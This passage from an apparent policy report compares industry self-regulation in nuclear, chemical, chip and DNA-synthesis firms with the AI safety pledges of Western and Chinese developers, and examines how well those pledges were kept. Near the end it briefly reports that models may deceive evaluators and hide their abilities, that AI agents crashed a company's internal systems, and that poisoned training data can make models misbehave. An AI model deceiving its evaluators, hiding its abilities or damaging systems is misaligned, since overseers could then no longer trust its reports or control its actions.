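Responsible Care appears to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that, in a sample of 2,963 plants, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, put the effect at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would save about $180 million a year.

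A likely reason the same code would reduce accidents but not pollution is that a company bears much of the harm from its own accidents, through a damaged plant, injured workers and lawsuits, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A member therefore benefits from following advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks, whereas following advice on reducing pollution may only cost it money.

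The association tightened Responsible Care after the first criticism. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme responded to Lenox's research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. Many critics had called for this, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warned against copying the older programme because it lacked certification.

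However, certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small effect. But a company can pass an audit and pollute as much as before if the auditor checks whether it has the right procedures and those procedures let it set its own targets.

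#### Protecting a shared reputation

Responsible Care did seem to help its members in another way. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) studied how 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries affected the share prices of other companies. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, and afterwards almost nothing. These losses shrank mainly when the accident was at a member company.

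Many things besides accidents move share prices, and the study's models explain only 1–2% of the variation. The result is still worrying, because investors became calmer about accidents at member companies in a period when, according to the pollution studies, membership did not make plants cleaner. King and Lenox had warned that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike from outside. Outsiders can learn less from how each company responds to public pressure when all of them have adopted the same code.

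King is more hopeful in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He thinks effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, judge compliance clearly and impartially, and give members a place to negotiate new rules. The later studies of certification suggest that impartial judging helps little unless the rules require members to achieve a result.

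### Chip makers

Chip factories etch silicon and clean equipment with fluorine-based gases called perfluorocompounds (PFCs), the best known of which are perfluorocarbons. Over a century, these gases have on average 10,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, and they can stay in the atmosphere for 2,000 to 50,000 years, according to the EPA.

No accident led to the chip makers' agreement. The World Semiconductor Council, a group of national and regional industry associations, had existed since 1996, mainly to deal with trade disputes and market access. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of December 1997, covered these gases, and in 1998 the council's members made them their top environmental priority. In April 1999 they announced a joint goal of cutting emissions to at least 10% below the 1995 level by the end of 2010. According to EPA's *International Activities*, companies belonging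 to the council made more than 90% of the world's semiconductors.

A single 1995 baseline would have been unfair to Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers, which had used hardly any of these gases that year. A cut from that level would have left them almost none. The members agreed that Korean companies would measure their cuts from their 1997 emissions and Taiwanese companies from an average based on 1997 and 1999. The later baselines let these companies join without giving up technology that their competitors already had.

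The goal applied to each association rather than each company, according to EPA's *PFC Emission Reduction Partnership for the Semiconductor Industry* (2002). This made agreement easier, since a company with an old factory could move more slowly if others moved faster. It also allowed a company that did little to benefit from the efforts of others. The council set common measurement methods so that emissions reported in different regions could be compared.

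In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed a parallel agreement with the American industry association, which acted for 21 manufacturers. From 1995 to 2010, companies with about 80% of American chip-making capacity reported their combined emissions to the agency, according to EPA's *2010-2011-2012 GHGRP Industrial Profiles* (2014). Combining the figures protected each company's secrets but also prevented outsiders from identifying the worst performers.

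In 2011 the semiconductor industry announced that, by its own figures, its greenhouse gas emissions had fallen by 32%, more than three times the cut it had promised (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, 2011). Semiconductor Digest attributes the reduction to factories replacing older cleaning gases with nitrogen trifluoride and starting to treat their exhaust. Nitrogen trifluoride is itself a strong greenhouse gas, but inside the equipment it breaks down easily and releases fluorine, which cleans well and is not a greenhouse gas.

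The Chinese association joined the council in 2006, seven years after the others had set the goal, and was still negotiating its own climate goal when EPA described the agreement. This gap mattered because chip production was already shifting towards China, Malaysia and Singapore. EPA (2016) provides an older analysis of how that shift affected the emissions the goal was meant to limit. The 32% reduction probably owes much more to the earlier members than to Chinese factories.

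In 2011 the council set a second goal of cutting emissions per square centimetre of silicon to 30% below their 2010 level by 2020. It also extended reporting to factories that members' companies ran outside the council's own regions. This time the industry fell short, with a reduction of 22.9%, according to I-Connect007's *Global Semiconductor Industry Meets to Discuss Challenges and Ambitions Beyond the Pandemic*. The second goal was weaker in one respect, because it limited emissions relative to output. Even with a 22.9% cut per square centimetre, total emissions rise if the industry produces over 30% more silicon.

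The council has kept meeting despite a severe political conflict over its members' products. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since 2022, yet the associations of China, Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei), Europe, Japan, Korea and the United States held their 30th meeting in Geneva in June 2026 (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). Governments can evidently compete strategically over an industry and still let its companies discuss shared problems.

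### DNA synthesis companies

Biologists often order custom-made DNA from specialised companies. Someone could use the same service to help obtain genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. Five gene synthesis companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to reduce this risk. Like the chip companies, they acted although none of them had had a disaster.

Chinese production was part of the consortium from the start. GenScript, one of the founders, has its headquarters in New Jersey and large operations in Nanjing. BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen, joined later.

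Members follow a common screening protocol. They compare each ordered gene with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they check the customer's identity and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the order. If the software finds a match, a specialist examines the order and may ask for more information or refuse the order. Members also keep records and can alert the authorities. The American government published its own screening guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

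The main gap is that companies outside the consortium do not have to follow its protocol. Screening takes skilled staff and sometimes means losing a sale, so a company that does not screen can be cheaper and faster. Governments could close part of this gap by requiring every seller to screen, or by letting publicly funded laboratories buy only from sellers that do. Screening software also detects known dangers better than unfamiliar ones, and customers can bypass the companies by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories.

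Nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented, so the consortium has no equivalent of the chip makers' 32%. Test orders could measure how many dangerous requests members catch, but not how many dangerous customers went elsewhere. But the consortium shows that companies with major operations in the United States and China can apply the same rules to the same kind of customer, in a field that both governments consider sensitive.

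### How the agreements compare

| | Shared exposure to one member's accident | Measurability | Outside audit | Sanctions | State backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Very high: Chernobyl damaged public trust in operators everywhere | Performance indicators exist, but serious accidents are too rare to compare | Specialists from other operators; reports stay confidential | Peer pressure; WANO cannot close a plant | National regulators, strongest in the US example of INPO |
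| Chemical makers | High after Bhopal, when an average accident cost others about 1.1% of their share price | High: American plants must report toxic emissions | Mandatory certification from 2005 | Expulsion possible, but none for poor performance by 2000 | Little direct support for the code |
| Chip makers | Low; the shared risk was regulation | High: emissions in tonnes | Combined company reports to EPA in the US | Voluntary goal for associations, not individual companies | EPA agreement with the US association |
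| DNA synthesis companies | Probably high: one attack could bring strict rules for all | Low: prevented attacks are invisible | Mostly members' own screening | Mainly loss of membership | Voluntary government guidance in the US |

Good data was not enough to make an agreement work. Chemical makers and chip makers could both measure their emissions, but only the chip makers promised to reduce them by a fixed amount. King and Lenox exposed the weakness of Responsible Care using emissions data that factories had to publish by law, not evidence produced by the programme itself.

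The chip makers' success is also weaker evidence for such agreements than it appears, because their first target was modest and they had a practical substitute for the worst gases. When they later set a harder target, they missed it. Companies tend to promise what they already expect to achieve, so a high success rate may only mean that the promises were easy to keep.

Shared exposure helped to start the nuclear and chemical agreements, but it did not determine how well they worked. After Bhopal, chemical companies needed to repair their industry's reputation, and a trade association can do that by changing either how companies behave or what the public believes. King and Lenox suggest that this distinguishes a shared reputation from a shared fishery, which publicity cannot restore. Nuclear operators had a reputation to protect too, but in the United States they also had a regulator that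 could close their plants. Four cases are too few to show how much of the difference in results was due to the regulator.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Nuclear operators gain little from each other's failures. A power company in Ohio can't win customers from one in Ukraine, and if the Ukrainian plant explodes, both suffer. By contrast, an AI developer's customers can often switch to a rival's model in days. After an accident at one developer, its competitors might gain customers, suffer from new regulation, or both.

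However, one company's safety problems can hurt its rivals even in fiercely competitive industries. Barnett and King cite studies of two such industries. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by about 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had made them. The harm can also cross borders, as it did when the Chernobyl accident hurt Western nuclear operators. If the public came to regard frontier AI as one dangerous technology, an accident with a Chinese model could harm American developers, and vice versa.

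This kind of shared fate gives a developer a reason to help its rivals avoid accidents. In the worked example of two competing developers, each decided only whether to be careful itself. Nuclear operators go further and send their own staff to improve other operators' plants, because a weak plant anywhere endangers them. An American developer that feared a Chinese accident would have the same reason to share methods for preventing one, as long as those methods did not also help the rival catch up.

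That condition is much harder to meet in AI. A visiting nuclear engineer learns little that would help his employer take the host's customers, but a visiting AI researcher who examined how a new model works, what it can do and where it fails would learn a great deal about the product on which the two companies compete. Chip makers compete at least as hard as AI developers, but their agreement covered waste gases, not circuit designs. For AI developers, the closest equivalents to waste gases are subjects such as protecting model weights from theft, describing incidents in a common format and refusing requests for help with biological weapons. An agreement on how capable a model may become would be more like an agreement to limit the speed of chips, which the World Semiconductor Council never tried.

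Screening DNA orders is particularly similar to screening requests to an AI model. In both industries, the main danger may come from customers who misuse a legitimate product, and a customer refused by one company can try another. A shared screening rule could cover closed models but not downloaded copies of open-weight ones, so it would miss much of what DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai currently release.

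AI also has no common unit comparable to a tonne of gas. Developers can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request or how quickly they report an incident, but these numbers don't add up to a total risk. Developers may therefore prefer to agree on procedures, as in Responsible Care. Their safety frameworks resemble a code that lets each factory set its own target, because each developer states the dangers it tests for and chooses its own thresholds. An outside auditor could confirm that a developer followed its framework without finding out whether the model was safe. The certification studies are a good reason to define at least some results before paying anyone to audit them.

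AI models are also replaced much faster than nuclear reactors. WANO took 11 years to complete its first 200 reviews, but its recommendations stay useful for years because reactors run for decades. A review of an AI developer that took a year would often describe a model the company no longer sold. WANO's reviews before start-up are therefore a better guide for AI than its routine visits, as long as the AI reviews take place before a developer starts using a model internally.

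Two features of the AI industry make cooperation easier than it was for the chemical industry. First, there are only about ten leading AI developers, compared with roughly 180 companies in the chemical makers' association. In a small group, one company may value the common benefit enough to contribute more than its share, and members can more easily notice when another stops contributing. Second, the developers have some experience with joint bodies, including international ones such as the Partnership on AI, which Baidu once belonged to.

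King and Lenox conclude that industry self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who understand the business but do not belong to it. No outsider has that role for both American and Chinese AI developers, and neither government is likely to let the other punish its companies. The nuclear industry's arrangement seems more realistic. Each country's authorities police their own companies, and operators exchange warnings and methods through an international body. A similar body for AI would have to work within national rules on reporting software flaws, and its reports might have to stay confidential, even from governments, for companies to be frank.

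An AI agreement would also need to include Chinese companies from the beginning. The chip makers set their goal in 1999 and could wait until 2006 to admit the Chinese association, because most chips were then made outside China and the gases did their damage slowly. Chinese AI developers are only about half a year behind Western ones, so an agreement that left them out for seven years would miss many generations of their models.

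## What have Western and Chinese developers promised?

Most leading AI developers in the United States and China have signed a voluntary safety pledge, but the two countries' developers have mostly signed different ones. Western companies mostly signed the Seoul Commitments of May 2024, and Chinese companies mostly signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. The two pledges cover many of the same precautions, but only the Seoul signatories made the most demanding promise, which was to hold back a model they could not make safe enough.

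### The Seoul Commitments

In 2023, 15 companies, none of them Chinese, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses) and to look for biological, cyber and other dangers to national security. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

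The British and South Korean governments sought a broader agreement at the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), the signatories promised to manage the risks of their models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about how they did it.

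Most of the detail concerns managing risks. Each signatory promises to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It will explain how it chose them, how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. If safeguards can't keep the risk below a threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

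Suppose a developer decides that a model must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model gives such help, the developer trains it to refuse these requests, monitors users and tightens security around the weights. If further tests show that people can still get the help easily, the developer has to stop. The threshold matters because the developer sets it before knowing how much money the model could make.

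Signatories promised to be accountable by assigning staff and resources to this work, and to be open by publishing how they carry it out and explaining what part outsiders play. They may withhold details that would increase the risk or reveal trade secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework describing its tests, thresholds and responses before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

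Two features of the text weaken these promises. First, each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". OpenAI would therefore consult the US government and Zhipu the Chinese government, and the text provides no way to reconcile the results. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), welcomed the pledge but said thresholds needed to be "interoperable". Second, companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons.

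The third weakness is the definition of frontier AI. The promises apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". If Chinese models are about half a year behind, a Chinese signatory could argue that the promises don't cover its newest model, even if that model is more dangerous than any that existed when the company signed. A Western company whose models have fallen behind could argue the same.

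### Who signed which pledge?

Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Seoul Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the organisers had approached others before the summit. Singer thinks those companies did not necessarily stay away for lack of interest.

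He hoped that more Chinese companies would sign at the Paris summit. On 7 February 2025, just before the summit, the British government added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, and two American ones, Nvidia and Magic, to the list, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). This brought the total to 20 companies, including three from China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not join.

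AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the 17 original signatories of the Chinese commitments under their registered names. The table gives their better-known names.

| Pledge | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Seoul only, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI |
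| Seoul only, February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia |
| Both | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Chinese only, December 2024 | 360, Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Tencent |

Moonshot AI, the most important absentee, did not sign the Seoul Commitments and was not among the first signatories in China. The Chinese list also includes companies that are not frontier developers, such as two telephone companies and Megvii, which is best known for face recognition.

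### The state's part in the Chinese pledge

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), the consortium that issued the Chinese commitments, works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank, drafted the commitments. CAICT also runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president is the alliance's secretary-general. The companies therefore signed a pledge written by a state body, although the text calls it industry self-regulation.

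Singer argues that the ministry's support gives the promises extra weight, because companies' initiatives in China usually follow the government's priorities. A company that ignored its promises might annoy the ministry that regulates much of its business. But the ministry also promotes the growth of the AI industry, so it has a reason to keep the promises undemanding. The number of signatories had risen to 22 by January 2026, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance.

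Earlier work by the alliance did lead to regulation. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations on AI and drew up a joint pledge of industry self-discipline. Singer says their recommendations became the foundation for the rules China introduced in 2021 and 2022 on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see online. A voluntary pledge can show officials which requirements companies can meet, and it gives companies time to prepare before the requirements become binding.

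This is only a rough guide to what will happen with catastrophic risk. Chinese officials already wanted to control online content, and the early rules helped them do so. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes "content security" as the immediate priority of Chinese policymakers in those years. Pledges about dangers that officials consider less urgent may take much longer to lead to a law, or may never lead to one.

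Voluntary promises can lead to laws in the United States too. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which the Seoul signatories had already promised to do. The California legislature acted independently of the bodies that drafted the pledge, whereas in China the same ministry can support a pledge and then help write the rules.

### How do the two texts compare?

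| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | By the company and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts before a release or update; for large models, a focus on general abilities and on fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", without further definition |
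| If safeguards are not enough | No development or deployment | No rule about stopping |
| Transparency | A public safety framework and reports on how the company applies it; more detail for home governments | Public information on safety measures, abilities, limitations and risks |
| Data security | No specific promise on training or user data | Checks for poisoned training data; encryption and access controls for operational data |
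| Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Regular simulated break-ins and a plan for responding to incidents |
| Open-source measures | No separate promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Responsibility within the company | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialised safety team |

The Chinese text is stronger on ordinary computer security. Poisoned training data, which someone has altered to make a model misbehave, can harm users whether or not the model is near the frontier. Its incident response plan could also help foreign companies if it included warning them, but the text doesn't mention this.

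Singer concludes that Chinese companies are converging with Western ones. Both groups promised to red-team models, be open about the models' limitations and set up internal safety teams, sometimes in nearly identical language. He infers that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. This is plausible because the Chinese text came seven months later and the Seoul organisers had already approached Chinese companies. Singer also sees a pattern in which China launches its own version of an international initiative before joining it. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

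However, Singer acknowledges that the Chinese commitments lack red lines, which are levels of danger that a company promises not to cross. The two texts also differ more on red-teaming than he suggests. He describes both as promises to look for severe threats, but the Chinese commitment mentions safety and reliability in everyday fields, not weapons or large cyber attacks. Its closest reference to catastrophic risk is a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in robots and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by using other software.

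The difference would matter most for an open-weight model. Suppose DeepSeek found that a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It could train the model to refuse such requests, warn the public about the remaining risk and publish the weights. DeepSeek could reasonably claim to have kept the Chinese commitments, even though users could remove the refusals. A Seoul signatory would have to consider the foreseeable misuse of the model without its refusals, and withhold the model if the risk remained above its threshold.

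Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to support economic growth and was still dealing with the effects of its crackdown on technology companies. The variety of signatories may be another reason. A telephone company that uses AI for customer service has little need for a rule about biological weapons, and a text that suits every member of a large alliance tends to be general.

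The two pledges therefore now agree on what companies should do before releasing a model, but not on when they should refuse to release it. This makes the Chinese pledge much less useful against catastrophic risk. The difference may be smaller in practice, though, because a Seoul signatory can set its thresholds so high that it never reaches them. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have accepted the Seoul stopping rule, so Chinese law and politics evidently don't prevent a company from promising to stop.

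### The Chinese pledge since 2025

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began work in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but it presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and his co-authors found that its main role was to represent China in international discussions, and that it was not set up to test models itself. Some of its members do test models.

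AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) adds that CnAISDA had no budget or staff of its own. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, had confirmed that the government supported the association, but its exact relationship to the government remained unclear. Foreign companies can approach CnAISDA to discuss AI safety with China, but it can't make promises for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

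In July 2025, CAICT and other members of CnAISDA presented a revised version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reproduces it in Chinese and English. The main addition to the 2024 version is a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, under which companies would join global discussions and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. This gives Chinese developers some political justification for exchanging safety methods with foreign rivals, although it doesn't specify what they should share or with whom.

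The revised text also includes a promise to assess how people could misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios". This makes it more explicit about misuse and brings it closer to the Seoul Commitments, but it still has no threshold or stopping rule. It is less explicit about loss of control because it no longer includes the passage on "uncontrollable elements".

The published text of this second round of commitments names no company signatories, and the institutions that presented it were universities, laboratories and think tanks. CAICT planned to put the commitments into practice with the companies that had already signed. So although AI Frontiers calls DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this round, that absence is weak evidence that DeepSeek has abandoned the promises it made in 2024.

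Chinese experts have gone further than Chinese companies on red lines. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. CAICT's 2026 report advises companies to decide how much risk from frontier AI they will accept, and gives OpenAI's safety framework as an example. CAICT, the think tank that drafted the Chinese pledge, thus accepts the idea behind the Seoul thresholds. It could propose thresholds for the next version of the pledge, but the companies and probably the ministry would have to agree.

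The alliance has since turned to AI agents. Under its leadership, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. On 8 May the ministry, the internet regulator and the planning agency issued China's first policy framework specifically for agents, according to AppSec Adventures' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The framework covers the development and governance of agents.

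The policy came three months after the pledge, which resembles the earlier pattern of industry promises preceding regulation. But officials might have written the policy without any pledge from companies, because they had another reason to act. OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China early that year, prompted several official security warnings in February and March.

### Pledges outside China

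The summit series that produced the Seoul Commitments has moved away from catastrophic risk. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al., 2026) describes how the series began with the existential risks of frontier AI and had turned to its practical effects by the India summit in February 2026. The company pledges made there, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, reflected this change. Participants agreed to improve understanding of how people use AI, partly to inform policy on jobs, and to test models in more languages and local settings, according to *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (Outlook Business, 2026).

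DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories, but no Chinese company. Testing in more languages can help with safety, since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hindi. Still, the New Delhi pledge is no substitute for the Seoul thresholds. The summit was also an awkward place to bring American and Chinese companies together, because India used the occasion to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that aims to counter China's AI efforts (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

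Companies can also sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives detailed guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act, including on transparency, copyright and risk assessment. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

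Signing the code is voluntary, but a Chinese developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must comply with the underlying AI Act unless an exemption applies. This could bring Western and Chinese companies under the same rules without any agreement between them. It would work only for developers that want European customers, and regulators would find the rules hardest to enforce against open-weight models that users download from elsewhere.

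Neither 2024 pledge requires an independent audit. The Seoul signatories promised to let outsiders red-team their models but to consider the results only "as appropriate", and the signatories of the Chinese pledge accepted oversight by "all stakeholders" without naming an auditor. A future pledge could require an audit, but an auditor who answered only to an American company's board couldn't easily reassure a Chinese rival, and one chosen by a Chinese ministry would have the same problem in the United States.

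## Have the developers kept their promises?

Western developers have published much of what they promised, while Chinese developers have published far less. Outsiders can rarely check whether either group follows its own rules, and no study has shown that the promises made AI safer. A company can ignore a strict safety framework after publishing it, and even a company that fully follows its framework can release a dangerous model if the framework is weak.

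### The White House commitments

The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the White House commitments of 2023, which Apple joined in July 2024 as the sixteenth company. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, the three indicators are whether the company describes its cybersecurity for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

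Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest with their colleagues. A zero means they found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The Forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments, which may have helped. But its members are among the largest AI developers, so they might have scored well without it.

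Four indicators covered the sharing of safety information, which is the part of the White House commitments closest to cooperation between rivals:

- All 16 companies belonged to a forum where they could share information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.
- Nine showed that they shared information with other companies.
- Seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum.
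- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

So joining a forum was easy, but there was much less evidence that anything useful passed through it.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two thirds.) Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a company's defences would help a thief, and some of the 11 barely develop models of their own. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, so a company can publish something about its security without revealing much that would help a thief.

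Some of the high scores mean little. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no models that produce either, so they passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps it promote them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

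The study is good evidence about what companies disclosed. It can't show whether the commitments changed their behavior, since they may already have been doing much of what they promised. The White House set up no system to monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after any future promise, each company publish a report on what it has changed.

### Who has published a safety framework?

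The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of the 20 signatories. By its evidence cutoff of 3 June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral AI and Z.ai had not. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia had also published theirs by early 2025, so at least 12 of the 20 signatories have published frameworks, and none of those 12 is Chinese.

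AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. Nearly eight months later, Z.ai still had no public framework. The Index does not cover the other two Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no framework either, but they never signed the Seoul Commitments, so they have not broken a promise to publish one.

The published frameworks are hard to compare, even on basic questions such as how large a disaster has to be to count. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's framework covers attacks that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and Google's gives no number. A biological attack that killed 500 people would therefore count under xAI's definition but might not under OpenAI's.

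Most companies also describe their capability thresholds in words. OpenAI has a "High" and a "Critical" level for each type of danger, but it doesn't clearly link most of these levels to a test result. If a new model did somewhat better than the last one on a biology test, an outsider couldn't tell from OpenAI's framework whether the company had to add safeguards.

It is also often unclear who would decide to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these risks. One of the Index's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company doesn't name anyone with the authority to apply them. This matters for cooperation because a rival can't tell in advance what either company would do.

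### What do Chinese developers disclose?

Five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with at least one release in the past year, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. She credits the finding to the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. It probably comes from Concordia's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, which she also cites. The report came out on 14 July, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

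The record looks far worse in a count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

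The two findings are compatible because Concordia counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted models. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's test results as covering its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in ten sizes and published test results only for the largest, SemiAnalysis would count one disclosure in ten releases, while Concordia would count the company as one that publishes results. The 857 models also include 116 research models, and some were released years before the Chinese AI Safety Commitments of December 2024.

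The 3.6% therefore doesn't measure how well Chinese companies have kept their promises. The Chinese commitments include red-teaming before release and providing public information about risks, but they don't clearly require companies to publish each test. SemiAnalysis warned that companies may have run tests privately. DeepSeek, for example, says it evaluates and attacks its own models, but SemiAnalysis did not count general statements like this. It also gave no comparable figure for American companies.

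More importantly, none of the major Chinese developers had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of the main catastrophic dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major releases. The way SemiAnalysis counted models doesn't explain this difference.

One reason for the difference is that Chinese law doesn't require more. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mostly concern AI applications and their effects on users, and don't oblige frontier developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. A government framework of September 2026 warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, but it creates no such duty either. The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving protection against extreme risks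 to government guidance.

The state may also sometimes discourage disclosure. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found, and said that all of them were already public. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the company later removed the list and announced that future findings would appear in state databases. Chinese companies must tell the authorities about serious cyber incidents but need not tell the public. Their technical papers describe some misbehaviour, such as AI agents that crashed a company's internal systems, but none that Colville reviewed reports an agent breaking into an outside company.

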